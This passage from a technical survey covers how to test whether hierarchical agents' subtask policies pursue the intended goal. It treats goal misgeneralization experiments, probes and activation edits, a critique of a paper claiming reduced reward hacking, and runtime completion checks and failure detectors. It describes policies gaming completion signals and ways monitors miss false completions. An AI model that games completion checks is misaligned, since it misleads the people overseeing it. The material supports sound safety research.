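| A. Green door in the corner, as in training | 98 | – | – | 2 |
| B. Green door moved along the wall | 95 | – | 2 | 3 |
| C. Brown door in the corner, green panel on the wall | 9 | 86 | – | 5 |
| D. Brown door, green panel and corner all apart | 8 | 83 | 2 | 7 |
| E. As D, without the panel | 71 | – | 6 | 23 |

The result in room A fits all three explanations. Room B nearly rules out the corner, but an inspector who tested only these two rooms would probably conclude that the policy had learned to find doors. In room C, the policy goes to the panel instead of a door in its usual place. It also goes to the panel in room D, where all three features are apart. The 95% interval for 83 runs out of 100 is about 74% to 89%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

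Room E shows that the policy can usually reach a brown door when nothing in the room is green. Suppose the policy reached the door from 64 starts only when the panel was absent, and from one start only when it was present. If the panel made no difference, these 65 starts should divide about evenly between the two groups. Jang and colleagues use McNemar's test to make this comparison between their conditions.

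The counts support the conclusion that, in rooms like these, a green panel attracts the policy more strongly than a brown door does. Doors may still attract it to some degree, since it went to the door in 71 runs in room E. The counts do not show whether the unintended endings produce completion signals. As in the lamp example, that depends on whether the completion condition measures the robot's position or relies on appearance.

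### Tests that use the hierarchy

Because the lower level of a hierarchical agent receives its subgoal from outside, an inspector can also test it by sending any subgoal directly, without waiting for the upper level to choose it. In many recent robots the subgoal is a written instruction, so experiments on instruction-following policies show what such a lower level might do, even though most of those experiments involve no upper level.

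#### Change the subgoal and keep the scene

If the policy pursues the subgoal it receives, its destination should change when the subgoal does. Two of the robots that Jang and colleagues tested behaved this way. When they received the instruction for another task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. With an empty instruction and the same starting states, they completed it in 3% and 5%.

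*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) swapped the instructions given to a policy called OpenVLA-OFT and found that its response depended on the scene. The policy completed the new task in 97% of episodes in the shared kitchen, but in 0–1% of episodes in scenes that had each been used for one training task. In those scenes, it completed the old task in 97–100% of episodes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar result for another policy, FastWAM, which went for the original object in 98.3% of trials and the newly named one in 0.5%.

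*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) explains the difference by examining the task files. The shared kitchen looks the same for all ten tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In the other scenes, the objects in view already identify the task, so the policy can succeed in training without using the instruction. The inspector should therefore swap subgoals in every type of scene, especially those where training used only one subtask. High scores in familiar scenes are little help in finding out what the policy pursues. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which examines policies on the same family of tasks, attributes reported accuracies above 90% largely to memorisation.

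An upper level may also issue a new instruction while a subtask is running. *DeRail* (2026) tests this by replacing the instruction after the robot has started to act, at progressively later stages of the first task. Only completing the new task counts as success, so a robot that finishes the old one fails.

The inspector can also replace the whole upper level. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept an agent's lower level fixed and gave it ideal subgoals a short distance ahead. The lower level handled these well, which showed that the agent's failures on long tasks came mainly from the subgoals its upper level chose.

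#### Keep the subgoal and change the scene

A policy may respond to its subgoal but have learned the wrong meaning for it. If the bowl was always beside the stove in training, the policy may have learned to treat "pick up the bowl" as "reach beside the stove". It would pass a swap test, because a different instruction would send it somewhere else, but moving the bowl would expose the error. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moves the target object to test vision-language-action models, and concludes in its subtitle that "instruction shortcuts override visual grounding".

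Removing an object can be as informative as moving one. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The best policy, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the scene's old training task in 60.9%. In one set of tasks, the researchers then removed the object the old task used. With the same instructions, average success across the three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. The old object had been drawing the policies away from tasks they could sometimes do.

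#### Start where the subtask is already complete

If an end state already holds, a policy that pursues it has nothing to do, but a policy that has learned a movement will probably perform it anyway. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) describes robots that kept lifting, aligning and turning an Allen key after the screw was tight. In *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent in a text-based household had to put two spray bottles in a particular place. It put one there, then repeatedly picked it up and put it back until it ran out of steps.

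Neither case proves that the policy had the wrong goal. A tight screw looks almost the same as a loose one, and the robots had no memory of tightening it. An inspector can test the goal by making completion visible, for example by starting the robot in front of an open door and asking it to open the door.

The designer must also decide whether a subtask that is already complete should produce a completion signal. *MobiAgent* (2026) instructs its success detector to accept a door or drawer that was already in the requested position. This suits a robot that only needs the drawer to be open, but it would not suit the taxi whose passenger is already at the destination and still requires a ride.

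#### Make the subtask impossible

If the inspector removes the door from the room and then asks the robot to reach it, any completion signal is false. The robot should time out or refuse. This test needs no judge, so it takes the least effort of the four.

Jang and colleagues gave two robots instructions such as "eat the cream cheese". The robots started moving in all 400 episodes. One completed some other kitchen task in 61% of its episodes, and the other did so in 73%. In a hierarchical agent, a completion condition that checked for the requested result would not count these as successes, but one that only checked whether the robot had finished something could.

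### Results that are hard to interpret

A test can only distinguish between features that it separates. In the constructed example, the green panel may attract the robot because it is bright or flat, not because it is green. An inspector can list what else could explain the counts and test again, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. The inspector can also generate many varied rooms and examine those where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of search during training. The search usually found distinguishing levels and made them more common, but it could not find any if the level generator never produced them, so it still depends on which features someone thought to vary.

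An unusual room may also confuse the policy for reasons unrelated to its goal. When *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* degraded the camera images in the shared kitchen, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 97% to 11%, but this shows only that the model depends on those images. The inspector should therefore add a room that is just as unusual but keeps the features together, such as the example's original room with a brown panel on the wall. If the robot still reaches the green door in about 98 runs, the panel's presence does not explain the other results. Favouring changes that could happen in use also helps, because a failure under those changes matters whatever its cause.

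The most common mistake is to conclude that a policy has the wrong goal when it is only unable to reach the right one. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which the agent gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its grid moves. Getting stuck is weak evidence of any goal, because a policy with a wrong goal should repeatedly end up in a particular other place.

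Langosco and colleagues make this distinction formal by comparing two explanations of a route τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the probability given to each goal beforehand. The other, p_device(τ), assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They count a policy as misgeneralizing if its reward is low and p_agent is higher on average. On a small grid, routes that led to the goal's old position were roughly eight million times more probable under the first explanation. Routes that wandered were about 20 times more probable under the second. The researchers generated these routes by hand-written rules, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify how low the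 reward must be.

For most inspectors, the practical answer is to measure capability separately, as in room E. This is necessary because distraction may not explain every failure. Fang and colleagues' policies still failed in 60% of episodes with the distracting object gone, so distraction explains only part of the original 80% failure rate. Inspectors can also compare the policy with one trained only on states that separate the features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such a policy to show how high a score was realistic, since some of their test mazes had no solution.

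These checks are sometimes inconclusive. SmolVLA, one of the six robots tested by Jang and colleagues, touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes with an empty instruction, but completed a task in only 2.5% of them. It also had the lowest success rate of the six on ordinary instructions, at 75.5%. The researchers could not determine whether it had selected no task or had selected one and failed to carry it out. In such a case, an inspector should record the failure and leave the goal undetermined, unless evidence from inside the network can identify it.

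## Looking inside a subtask policy's network

Some robot policies, like SmolVLA, do too little for anyone to infer a goal from their behaviour. An inspector with access to a policy's network can also study what happens inside it. Much of this work concerns the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

| Method | What the inspector does | What it can show about a subgoal | What it leaves open |
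|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Changes small parts of the input and measures the effect on the output | Which parts of the image affect the next action | Why they matter, and whether the policy is heading for them |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict a quantity from the activations | That the activations contain the information | Whether the policy uses it |
| Intervention | Alters the activations and watches the behaviour | That certain activations affect where the policy goes | Whether they have the same effect in other situations |
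| Distillation | Trains a small decision tree or program to imitate the policy | A readable rule that predicts the policy's actions | Whether the rule holds where nobody has compared the two |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of the input image by its effect on the policy's output. In one common version, the inspector blurs a small patch, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Other versions use gradients, mask whole objects, or plot attention weights, which measure how much the network uses each part of its input. If the map for a "reach the door" policy were brightest on a green panel, the inspector would have good reason to test the panel.

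Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation experimentally. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of a game and drawing the map again.

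- In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map was bright around a gap in the bricks. This fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim for such "tunnels". But when the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the gap became less bright on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.
- In Amidar, the map was bright on the displayed score. Falsifying the score in four different ways changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died sooner, but the map hardly changed.
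- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on the map.

In the second case, the map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. They recommend turning each map into a claim with three parts: the salient feature, what the agent has learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. For the robot in the last section, the claim might be that the panel is salient because the policy has learned to locate green objects, so the robot will go to the panel even when the door is somewhere else. Running the robot in a room where the panel and the door are apart could disprove this claim.

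### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe tests whether a particular quantity can be read from the activations. The inspector freezes the policy, records its activations in many states where the right answer is known, and trains one vector of weights w_k for each possible answer k. For a vector of activations g, the probe computes

score_k = w_k · g

and selects the answer with the highest score. Probes are simple on purpose, because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself.

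*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was flat and had no built-in model of how the game works. For each square, the researchers trained one probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe's output was one of the four directions or "never". The correct output depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended.

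Each probe received the 32 activations that the network stores for one square in one layer, so it had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, and it did far worse. The network had therefore computed something about the future that a linear probe could not easily extract from the board. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the network probes' predictions improved over those steps, as one would expect if the agent was refining a plan.

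#### Easy comparisons and hard ones

A probe's accuracy also depends on which alternatives it has to tell apart. *PR-OPD* (2026) studies language-model agents that carry out household tasks described in text. Its probes classified activations by whether they were recorded with a "skill" text generated from the agent's own run or with something else in its place. The table gives the results for the middle layers of two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Guessing would score about 50%.

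| Alternative to the run's own skill text | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No skill text, or unrelated text | 88.6–99.8% for both | 88.6–99.8% for both |
| The same text with its tokens shuffled | 98.3% | 86.2% |
| The skill text from another run | 79.4% | 65.4% |

Most of the accuracy in the first row could come from detecting that a skill text was present, so that row alone doesn't show that the network represents its assigned skill almost perfectly. For a subtask policy, the inspector should use other real subgoals as the alternatives, preferably in the same scene.

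#### Subgoals that are present but not pursued

Even a very accurate probe does not show that the policy acts on what the probe reads. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, linear probes recovered the newly named object from robot policies' activations with high accuracy, yet the policies favoured the original object. FastWAM nearly always went for the original object, and two other policies, tested on real robot arms, did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

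The new instructions did have some effect. The researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers into provisional actions and compared these with the actions predicted under the original instruction. Naming another object in the scene changed the predictions more than naming one that was absent, and a random sentence changed them most. Measuring only whether the subgoal affected the actions would have missed that it rarely changed the robot's destination. The researchers also found that the target word's attention could remain on the original object, and that fine-tuning had made the activations group by scene more than by object.

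### Changing the activations

To find out whether the policy uses a quantity, the inspector can change its representation and see what the policy does. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's own weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding w_k to the activations raises the probe's score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. A large enough edit will therefore usually make the probe output k whether or not the policy responds, so only the policy's behaviour counts as evidence.

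Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and they added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with edits to the agent's planned path and 200 with edits to a box's planned path. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

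| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent uses the information. However, the random vectors' success rates in the agent-path levels varied so much (a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points over five sets of vectors) that some of the vectors must have redirected the agent quite often. An inspector who tried only one random vector could easily get a misleading control.

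#### Probes that pick up too much

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar Sokoban agent, also flat, without relying on probes. Its network has 96 *channels*, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. They inspected every channel by hand and found 59 that represent future moves. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction.

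To test this, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, and erasing more channels might do more damage, so they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%.

They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with edits based on probes.

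| What the edit concerned | Path channels | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Movement of the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels merely correlated with the plan. Both kinds of channel improve a probe's predictions, so training it does not favor causes over correlates. The scores for the agent's movement are low partly because the movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. For this reason, the 20.7% can't safely be compared with the 98.8% in the previous table, which also comes from another agent and from purpose-built levels.

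The same analysis shows how a policy can behave as intended for an unintended reason. The training reward penalised the agent 0.1 per step, so it should prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent a route's length. The network extends possible routes from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and a short route is usually chosen because its two ends meet first. By exploiting this, they got the agent to take the longer of two routes. This mechanism is harmless in ordinary puzzles, and a test using only those would have missed it.

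#### Edits that lead somewhere else

An earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), showed that editing a network's activations can redirect a policy without giving full control over it. The paper examines a flat agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers found channels that tracked the cheese's location and replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze, which could shift the policy's target to where the cheese had been in that maze. But when that place was in the bottom right, the policy usually went to the top right instead, where the cheese had been during training.

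The agent's destination in these runs suggests that the policy had a second tendency left over from training. A log of only whether each edit worked would have omitted this evidence and shown the runs simply as failures.

### Subtasks inside a sequence model

Hierarchical tasks can leave traces in a network even if nobody trains it as a hierarchy. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to predict the next action of expert agents. The experts visited coloured places in a given order, in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained only observations and actions, without rewards or labels for the current subgoal.

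In the grid world, linear probes could still decode which place the expert was heading for, and they became more confident as the expert moved and revealed more of its route. To test whether these representations could also control behaviour, the researchers trained a small matrix U for each subgoal, which changed the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

Switching on these matrices in the right order made the network complete new tasks with a high success rate, including longer sequences and orders not used in training.

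Probes could decode the subgoal in layers from the middle of the network to its end, but the matrices steered it best near the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers are already turning the subgoal into individual actions. If an inspector edits only the layer where a probe is most accurate and the policy's behavior doesn't change, the subgoal may still affect the policy through earlier layers.

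#### Finding the switches without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues next froze the network and trained a second one to control it without being told the subgoals. At each step, this "metacontroller" proposes a new control code z̃ and mixes it with the previous one:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The metacontroller keeps the old code when β is near 0 and replaces it with the new one when β is near 1. It learned to keep β near 0 most of the time and raise it when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. The researchers call the resulting division into subtasks "essentially perfect", and in the three example runs they show of the four-legged robot, the switches line up with the true changes. When they trained both networks together instead, β usually rose once at the start of the sequence and never again. The options learned by option-critic tend to have the opposite fault, stopping at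 every step.

This second network turns the system into a hierarchy, with β as a learned termination condition. During training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including what the expert did later, and it learned where the expert's behaviour changed. A switch is therefore not evidence of success. If the experts had habitually turned away just before reaching the blue square, the metacontroller would probably have learned to switch there too. An inspector who names such a segment "go to blue" should check the name on new runs, as with any other learned option.

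### Copying the policy into a tree or a program

In *policy distillation*, the inspector trains a simpler model to imitate the policy and reads that model instead. A decision tree might contain the rule "if the door is to the left, turn left". Some researchers instead write policies as short programs. Atrey and colleagues mention work by Verma and others that uses specialised programming languages to make policies readable.

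The first step is to run the policy and record its action in each state. But a tree trained only on these records will make small mistakes and drift into states that the policy never visited. A common remedy is to run the tree, record the action the policy would take in each state the tree reached, add these records to the data, and retrain the tree.

The tree describes the policy only as far as the two agree, so the inspector has to measure that agreement, called *fidelity*. If a tree picks the same action as the policy in 98% of steps and disagreements are independent, the two will agree throughout a 50-step run only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Many disagreements are harmless, but one at the wrong moment can change where the run ends. The inspector should therefore compare end states and completion signals as well as individual actions, using starting states that were not used to build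 the tree.

Fidelity also has to hold when the surroundings change. A tree can use only the variables it is given. If the inspector provided the position of the door but not the colours of objects, the tree for a policy that follows green objects would have to describe the policy in terms of the door. That tree could agree with the policy at nearly every step in rooms with green doors, so fidelity is best measured in rooms where the door and the green panel are apart.

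If the tree performs well enough, the designer can put it into the agent in place of the network. The agent then follows the same rules the designer reads, so it no longer matters how closely the tree matches the old policy. The designer still needs to run the same tests of where the subtask ends and what goal the agent pursues when it follows the tree.

### Testing one subtask policy from the inside

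None of the probing and intervention studies above examined the network of a subtask policy in an agent trained as a hierarchy. Their methods should still apply, since a subtask policy is also a network that maps observations to actions, but their success rates may differ. The following procedure combines these methods with the altered rooms from the behavioural tests.

1. Collect runs in which the assigned subgoal, the completion condition and any rival features vary separately. Save the activations at several layers.
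2. Train a linear probe for each of these quantities. Set aside whole rooms for testing, because neighbouring steps of one run are almost identical.
3. Train control probes on the policy's input, on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, and on shuffled labels.
4. Edit the activations along the directions that the probes found, at more than one layer, and record where the policy goes.
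5. Repeat the edits with many random directions of the same size.
6. Check that the policy still moves competently after each edit. A robot that stops or wanders is probably damaged and not redirected.

In the next constructed example, an inspector applies this to the robot that learned "reach the door" in rooms with green doors. The policy can receive four different subgoals, and each room is divided into four quarters, so guessing scores 25% in the first three rows and 50% in the last.

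| What the probe reads | Trained policy | Untrained copy | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned subgoal | 99% | 97% | 25% |
| The quarter that contains the door | 74% | 46% | 26% |
| The quarter that contains the green panel | 95% | 58% | 24% |
| Whether the completion condition holds | 90% | 71% | 50% |

The 99% in the first row is unsurprising, because the policy receives the subgoal as an input and even random weights pass most of it on. The results for the door and the panel are more informative, because training made both easier to read from the network. The panel is easier to read than the door, but this doesn't establish which one the policy is following, since a bright green object may be easier to detect.

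The inspector then edits the activations so that the door, or the panel, seems to be in a different quarter. In 100 runs with each kind of edit, the robot goes to the new quarter 14 times after door edits, 79 times after panel edits, and 6 times after random edits. Together with the behavioural results, this is good evidence that the policy mainly follows the panel. The door may have a slight influence, as the 95% interval for 14 out of 100 is about 8% to 22%.

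#### Probing for completion

A probe for the completion condition, if trained on ordinary runs, could be detecting either what the system counts as complete or what the designer would, because the two agree in most runs. To separate them, the inspector needs runs in which a completion signal was false. In the earlier stairs example, 20 of the 400 signals were false, so a probe that called every signalled ending good would be right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy would reveal the failure, because the probe would score only 50%.

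Twenty false completions are also very few to train a probe on. If a layer has 512 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labeling of 400 runs perfectly, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training runs therefore doesn't show whether the activations distinguish false completions from real ones, and the inspector has to collect more false completions or use fewer activations.

A probe might also learn to recognise late steps rather than completion, since completions come at the end of a run. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a probe's average output over successful and failed robot episodes, with every episode rescaled to run from 0% to 100%. This makes it easy to see when the two kinds of run begin to differ, but the same percentage can stand for very different numbers of steps, because a successful run often ends early while a failed one continues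 until time runs out. Comparing runs at the same step count avoids this problem.

If the policy itself determines when to stop, the inspector can shift its activations towards "complete" halfway through a run and see whether the policy stops. If a separate program determines this, the edit can change only the robot's movements, so the inspector needs to test the completion condition separately.

#### When the inspector finds nothing

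A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may represent it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues found future moves represented in dozens of channels, so changing one copy may leave others to guide the policy. Larger edits might overcome this, but they can push the network into states that it never reaches in normal use. When either test fails, it is usually better to report an inconclusive result than to conclude that the policy lacks the goal.

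### Agents designed to be readable

Instead of decoding a finished network, a designer can build part of the agent from rules that people can read. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, did this for the upper level of an agent that they trained as a hierarchy. A robot has to find its way through connected rooms, some of them locked, and the upper level learns logical rules about what each subtask requires and what it achieves. One of the learned rules is

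ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X, Y), Lock(X, Y, C), hasKeyColor(C)

Under this rule, a robot in room X can reach room Y through a lock of colour C if it has a key of that colour. Under another rule, the robot obtains a key by reaching the room that contains it. In a second environment, the rules correctly included the requirement to visit a red circle before a yellow one, which nobody had told the agent. Xu and Fekri report that their agent needed about 40% less experience than an ordinary hierarchical agent.

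Such rules can help an inspector. For example, the robot can hold only one key at a time, but none of the published rules describes what happens to the first key when the robot reaches a room with a second. A reader can notice this gap in a minute and test it. But Xu and Fekri did not measure how well people understand the rules. They assume the rules are interpretable because logical rules are readable.

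The readable part also doesn't cover what happens within a subtask. The policies that move the robot are trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and are as opaque as any other. A human expert writes the predicates, such as ReachRoom, and the environment reports whether each one is true. A subtask ends only when its predicate is true, so every ending counts as a success. If the environment wrongly reported ReachRoom as true while the robot was still in the doorway, the rule would look the same. The upper level would also treat the faulty subtask as reliable, because its only test is whether the measured success rate is above 90%, and the same predicate determines that rate. The methods in this section would still be necessary for each subtask policy.

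#### The Horcrux model

*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) proposes a design meant to be readable at every level. A planner produces goals, a coordinator passes them on, and several executors carry them out. All of these modules are transformers in the style of GPT-2. The paper includes diagrams that trace attention and activations through the modules. It claims that breaking a task into 12 to 25 steps reduces reward hacking by 34% across four kinds of failure.

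The experiment contains no robot, simulated body or environment to act in, although the paper's title refers to embodied AI. Sahoo and Junkin trained the model on 1,000 samples from a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers and tested it on 50 more. Each kind of failure had between 0 and about 25 test samples. With so few, a fall of about a third could mean 12 hacked answers out of 25 becoming 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sahoo and Junkin give no significance test for the reduction, and they answered "There is no need" to the conference checklist's question about statistical significance.

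The measurements also have problems. The paper sorts activations into "reward tampering", "specification gaming" and "normal" using thresholds the researchers chose on validation data, so the diagrams partly reflect those choices. It also derives a risk of reward hacking from how well the executors agree, but reports an agreement score of 0.164 with no variation. That score cannot distinguish a hacked answer from an honest one, whether it is one figure for the whole test set or the same figure for every sample. The correlation between proxy reward and true reward was −0.283, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.52 to just below zero for 50 independent samples.

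Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the link between the number of steps and reward hacking is only a correlation, and that the model's limited capacity might explain it. They leave experiments that disable the components identified in their diagrams for future work. The paper proposes a readable hierarchy, but its 34% is not evidence that such a hierarchy prevents unintended completion. A direct test would train agents with and without the planner on a physical or simulated task with a known loophole, and count how often each agent exploits it, using a measure that neither was trained on.

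## Checking completion while the agent runs

The methods so far take time, so they are mostly for use before the agent is deployed. After deployment, nobody judges each completion signal, and the upper level starts the next subtask a moment later. A program can still run quick checks before the signal reaches the upper level and withhold it if the subtask's ending looks wrong.

### Checks at the hand-over

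Suppose the delivery robot has just signalled that it has reached the stairs. The table lists four checks that a program could make before "go down" begins.

| Check | What the program compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent completion test | The signal with a measurement that the completion condition does not use | A wrong end state that fooled the completion condition | Errors that both measurements share |
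| Entry condition of the next subtask | The current state with states from which "go down" has succeeded | An ending that would leave the next subtask stuck | A bad ending from which the next subtask can still start |
| Duration | The number of steps with its usual range | Suspiciously short runs, and very long ones | A harmful route of ordinary length |
| Distance from familiar end states | The end state with good end states recorded earlier | Odd endings, such as the edge of a loading dock | A bad ending that looks like a good one |

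Of the four checks, only the independent test measures the outcome. If the completion condition relies on a camera, for example, the test could use the robot's position on a map. The duration and distance checks can show only that a run was unusual. The duration check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a robot that signals completion after 3 seconds when the journey normally takes 40 has probably not made the journey. None of the checks covers the whole route, so checking a rule about forbidden wards still requires something like the taxi's reward machine, running from the start of the subtask.

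When a check fails, the robot can stop, ask a person or try again. Each new try gives a bad ending another chance to pass, as does running a success detector repeatedly. If a check wrongly passes 10% of bad endings, the chance that it passes at least one of five bad endings is 41%, assuming independent errors. The designer should therefore limit the number of attempts and log every failed check, even if a later attempt passes.

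### Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

Duration and distance are numbers, so someone has to decide where "usual" ends. *Conformal calibration* does this using successful runs alone:

1. Collect n runs that an independent judge has accepted, under the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. Give each run a score that is higher for stranger runs.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α.
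4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm when a new run scores above the threshold.

With 99 runs and α at 5%, k is 95. If a new run is a success of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The run triggers an alarm only if its score is among the five highest, which happens 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores. With fewer than 19 runs, k would be larger than n, so there are too few scores to set a 5% threshold.

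The constructed example below applies this to the 5,000 completions from the earlier stairs example. An estimated 123 of them were false: 48 at the top of the stairs, 30 against the wall and 45 at the loading dock. The score is the distance from the robot's end state to the nearest state in a separate set of good end states.

| False-alarm rate α | Threshold | False alarms among 4,877 good endings | False completions caught | False completions missed | Share of alarms that are right |
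|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 m (90th score) | 488 | 71 | 52 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.4 m (95th score) | 244 | 63 | 60 | 21% |
| 1% | 0.9 m (99th score) | 49 | 48 | 75 | 49% |

The method controls only the false alarm rate. How many false completions it catches depends on how unusual they look, which can't be estimated from the calibration runs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm catches all 45 false completions at the dock, 15 of the 30 against the wall, and 3 of the 48 at the top of the stairs. Some of those 48 robots may have come through the forbidden ward and stopped in an ordinary place. No threshold on this score would separate such runs from the good ones, so detecting them requires a different check.

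The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. The true false-alarm rate is usually between about 2% and 10% for a particular set of 99 runs, and between about 4% and 6% for a set of 999. False alarms add up over a task just as false completions do, so five hand-overs at 5% each would interrupt about 23% of flawless tasks. Using four checks at a single hand-over, each at 5%, could stop up to 20% of good endings. Setting each check to 1.25% keeps the total at or below 5%, but each check then needs at least 79 calibration runs.

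The judge in step 1 matters because accepting the completion signal as proof of success can make the alarm miss many failures. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration runs accepted this way really ended at the loading dock, and those runs had the ten highest scores. The 95th score would then come from one of those ten, and the alarm would miss 55% of later dock endings on average, even though every dock ending scores higher than every good ending.

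### Rechecking the subgoal along the way

A check at the hand-over comes too late if the subgoal stops making sense before then. In the timed-subgoal method HiTS, the ship keeps pursuing its subgoal until the time runs out, even if the drawbridge opens at an unexpected time. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022) changed this in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* by letting the upper level reconsider the subgoal at every step.

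At each step, the upper level works out which subgoal it would choose now. It reuses the random numbers from its original choice, so exploration noise alone does not produce a different answer. The researchers tried two rules for replacing the current subgoal:

- replace it if the estimated value of the new one is higher by more than half the usual spread of these estimates;
- replace it if the two subgoals call for movements that differ by more than the average of their speeds.

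The upper level's discounting also had to change. It normally discounts reward once per subtask, so an upper level that controls the length of its subtasks can reduce the weight of a future penalty by fitting in more subtasks before it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a penalty two subtasks away has a weight of 0.81, but if the agent splits the same period into ten subtasks, the weight falls to 0.35. Discounting by elapsed time removes the incentive to add subtasks.

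Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. Two included random events: a drawbridge that opened at step 400, 500 or 600, and moving platforms that sometimes froze. The method had a higher success rate than HiTS on four tasks, including both random ones. In the drawbridge task, many interruptions came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open, and a ship could not pass until step 63 of the opening.

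These results concern subgoals that have gone out of date. The experiments did not test whether the agent's completion signals were correct. A robot that falsely reports reaching the stairs has already ended that subtask, leaving no subgoal to recheck. The method might limit the damage afterwards by abandoning "go down" if the upper level has learned that starting it from a loading dock brings little reward.

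### Failure detectors for robot policies

More recent detectors monitor the lower level. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which monitors robot policies that imitate human demonstrations and learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent version trains a network to turn familiar observations into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to map to points farther from zero, so the detector uses the squared distance from zero as its failure score.

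*SAFE* (2025) uses the activations in the last layer of the policy, a vision-language-action model, to estimate how likely a run is to fail. It trains a small network to make this estimate on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tests it on tasks left out of training.

Both methods use a conformal threshold that changes during the run:

threshold at step t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t, and h_t is a margin. The margins are wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. If each step had a separate 5% threshold instead, 100 steps with independent scores would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of successful runs.

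| | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
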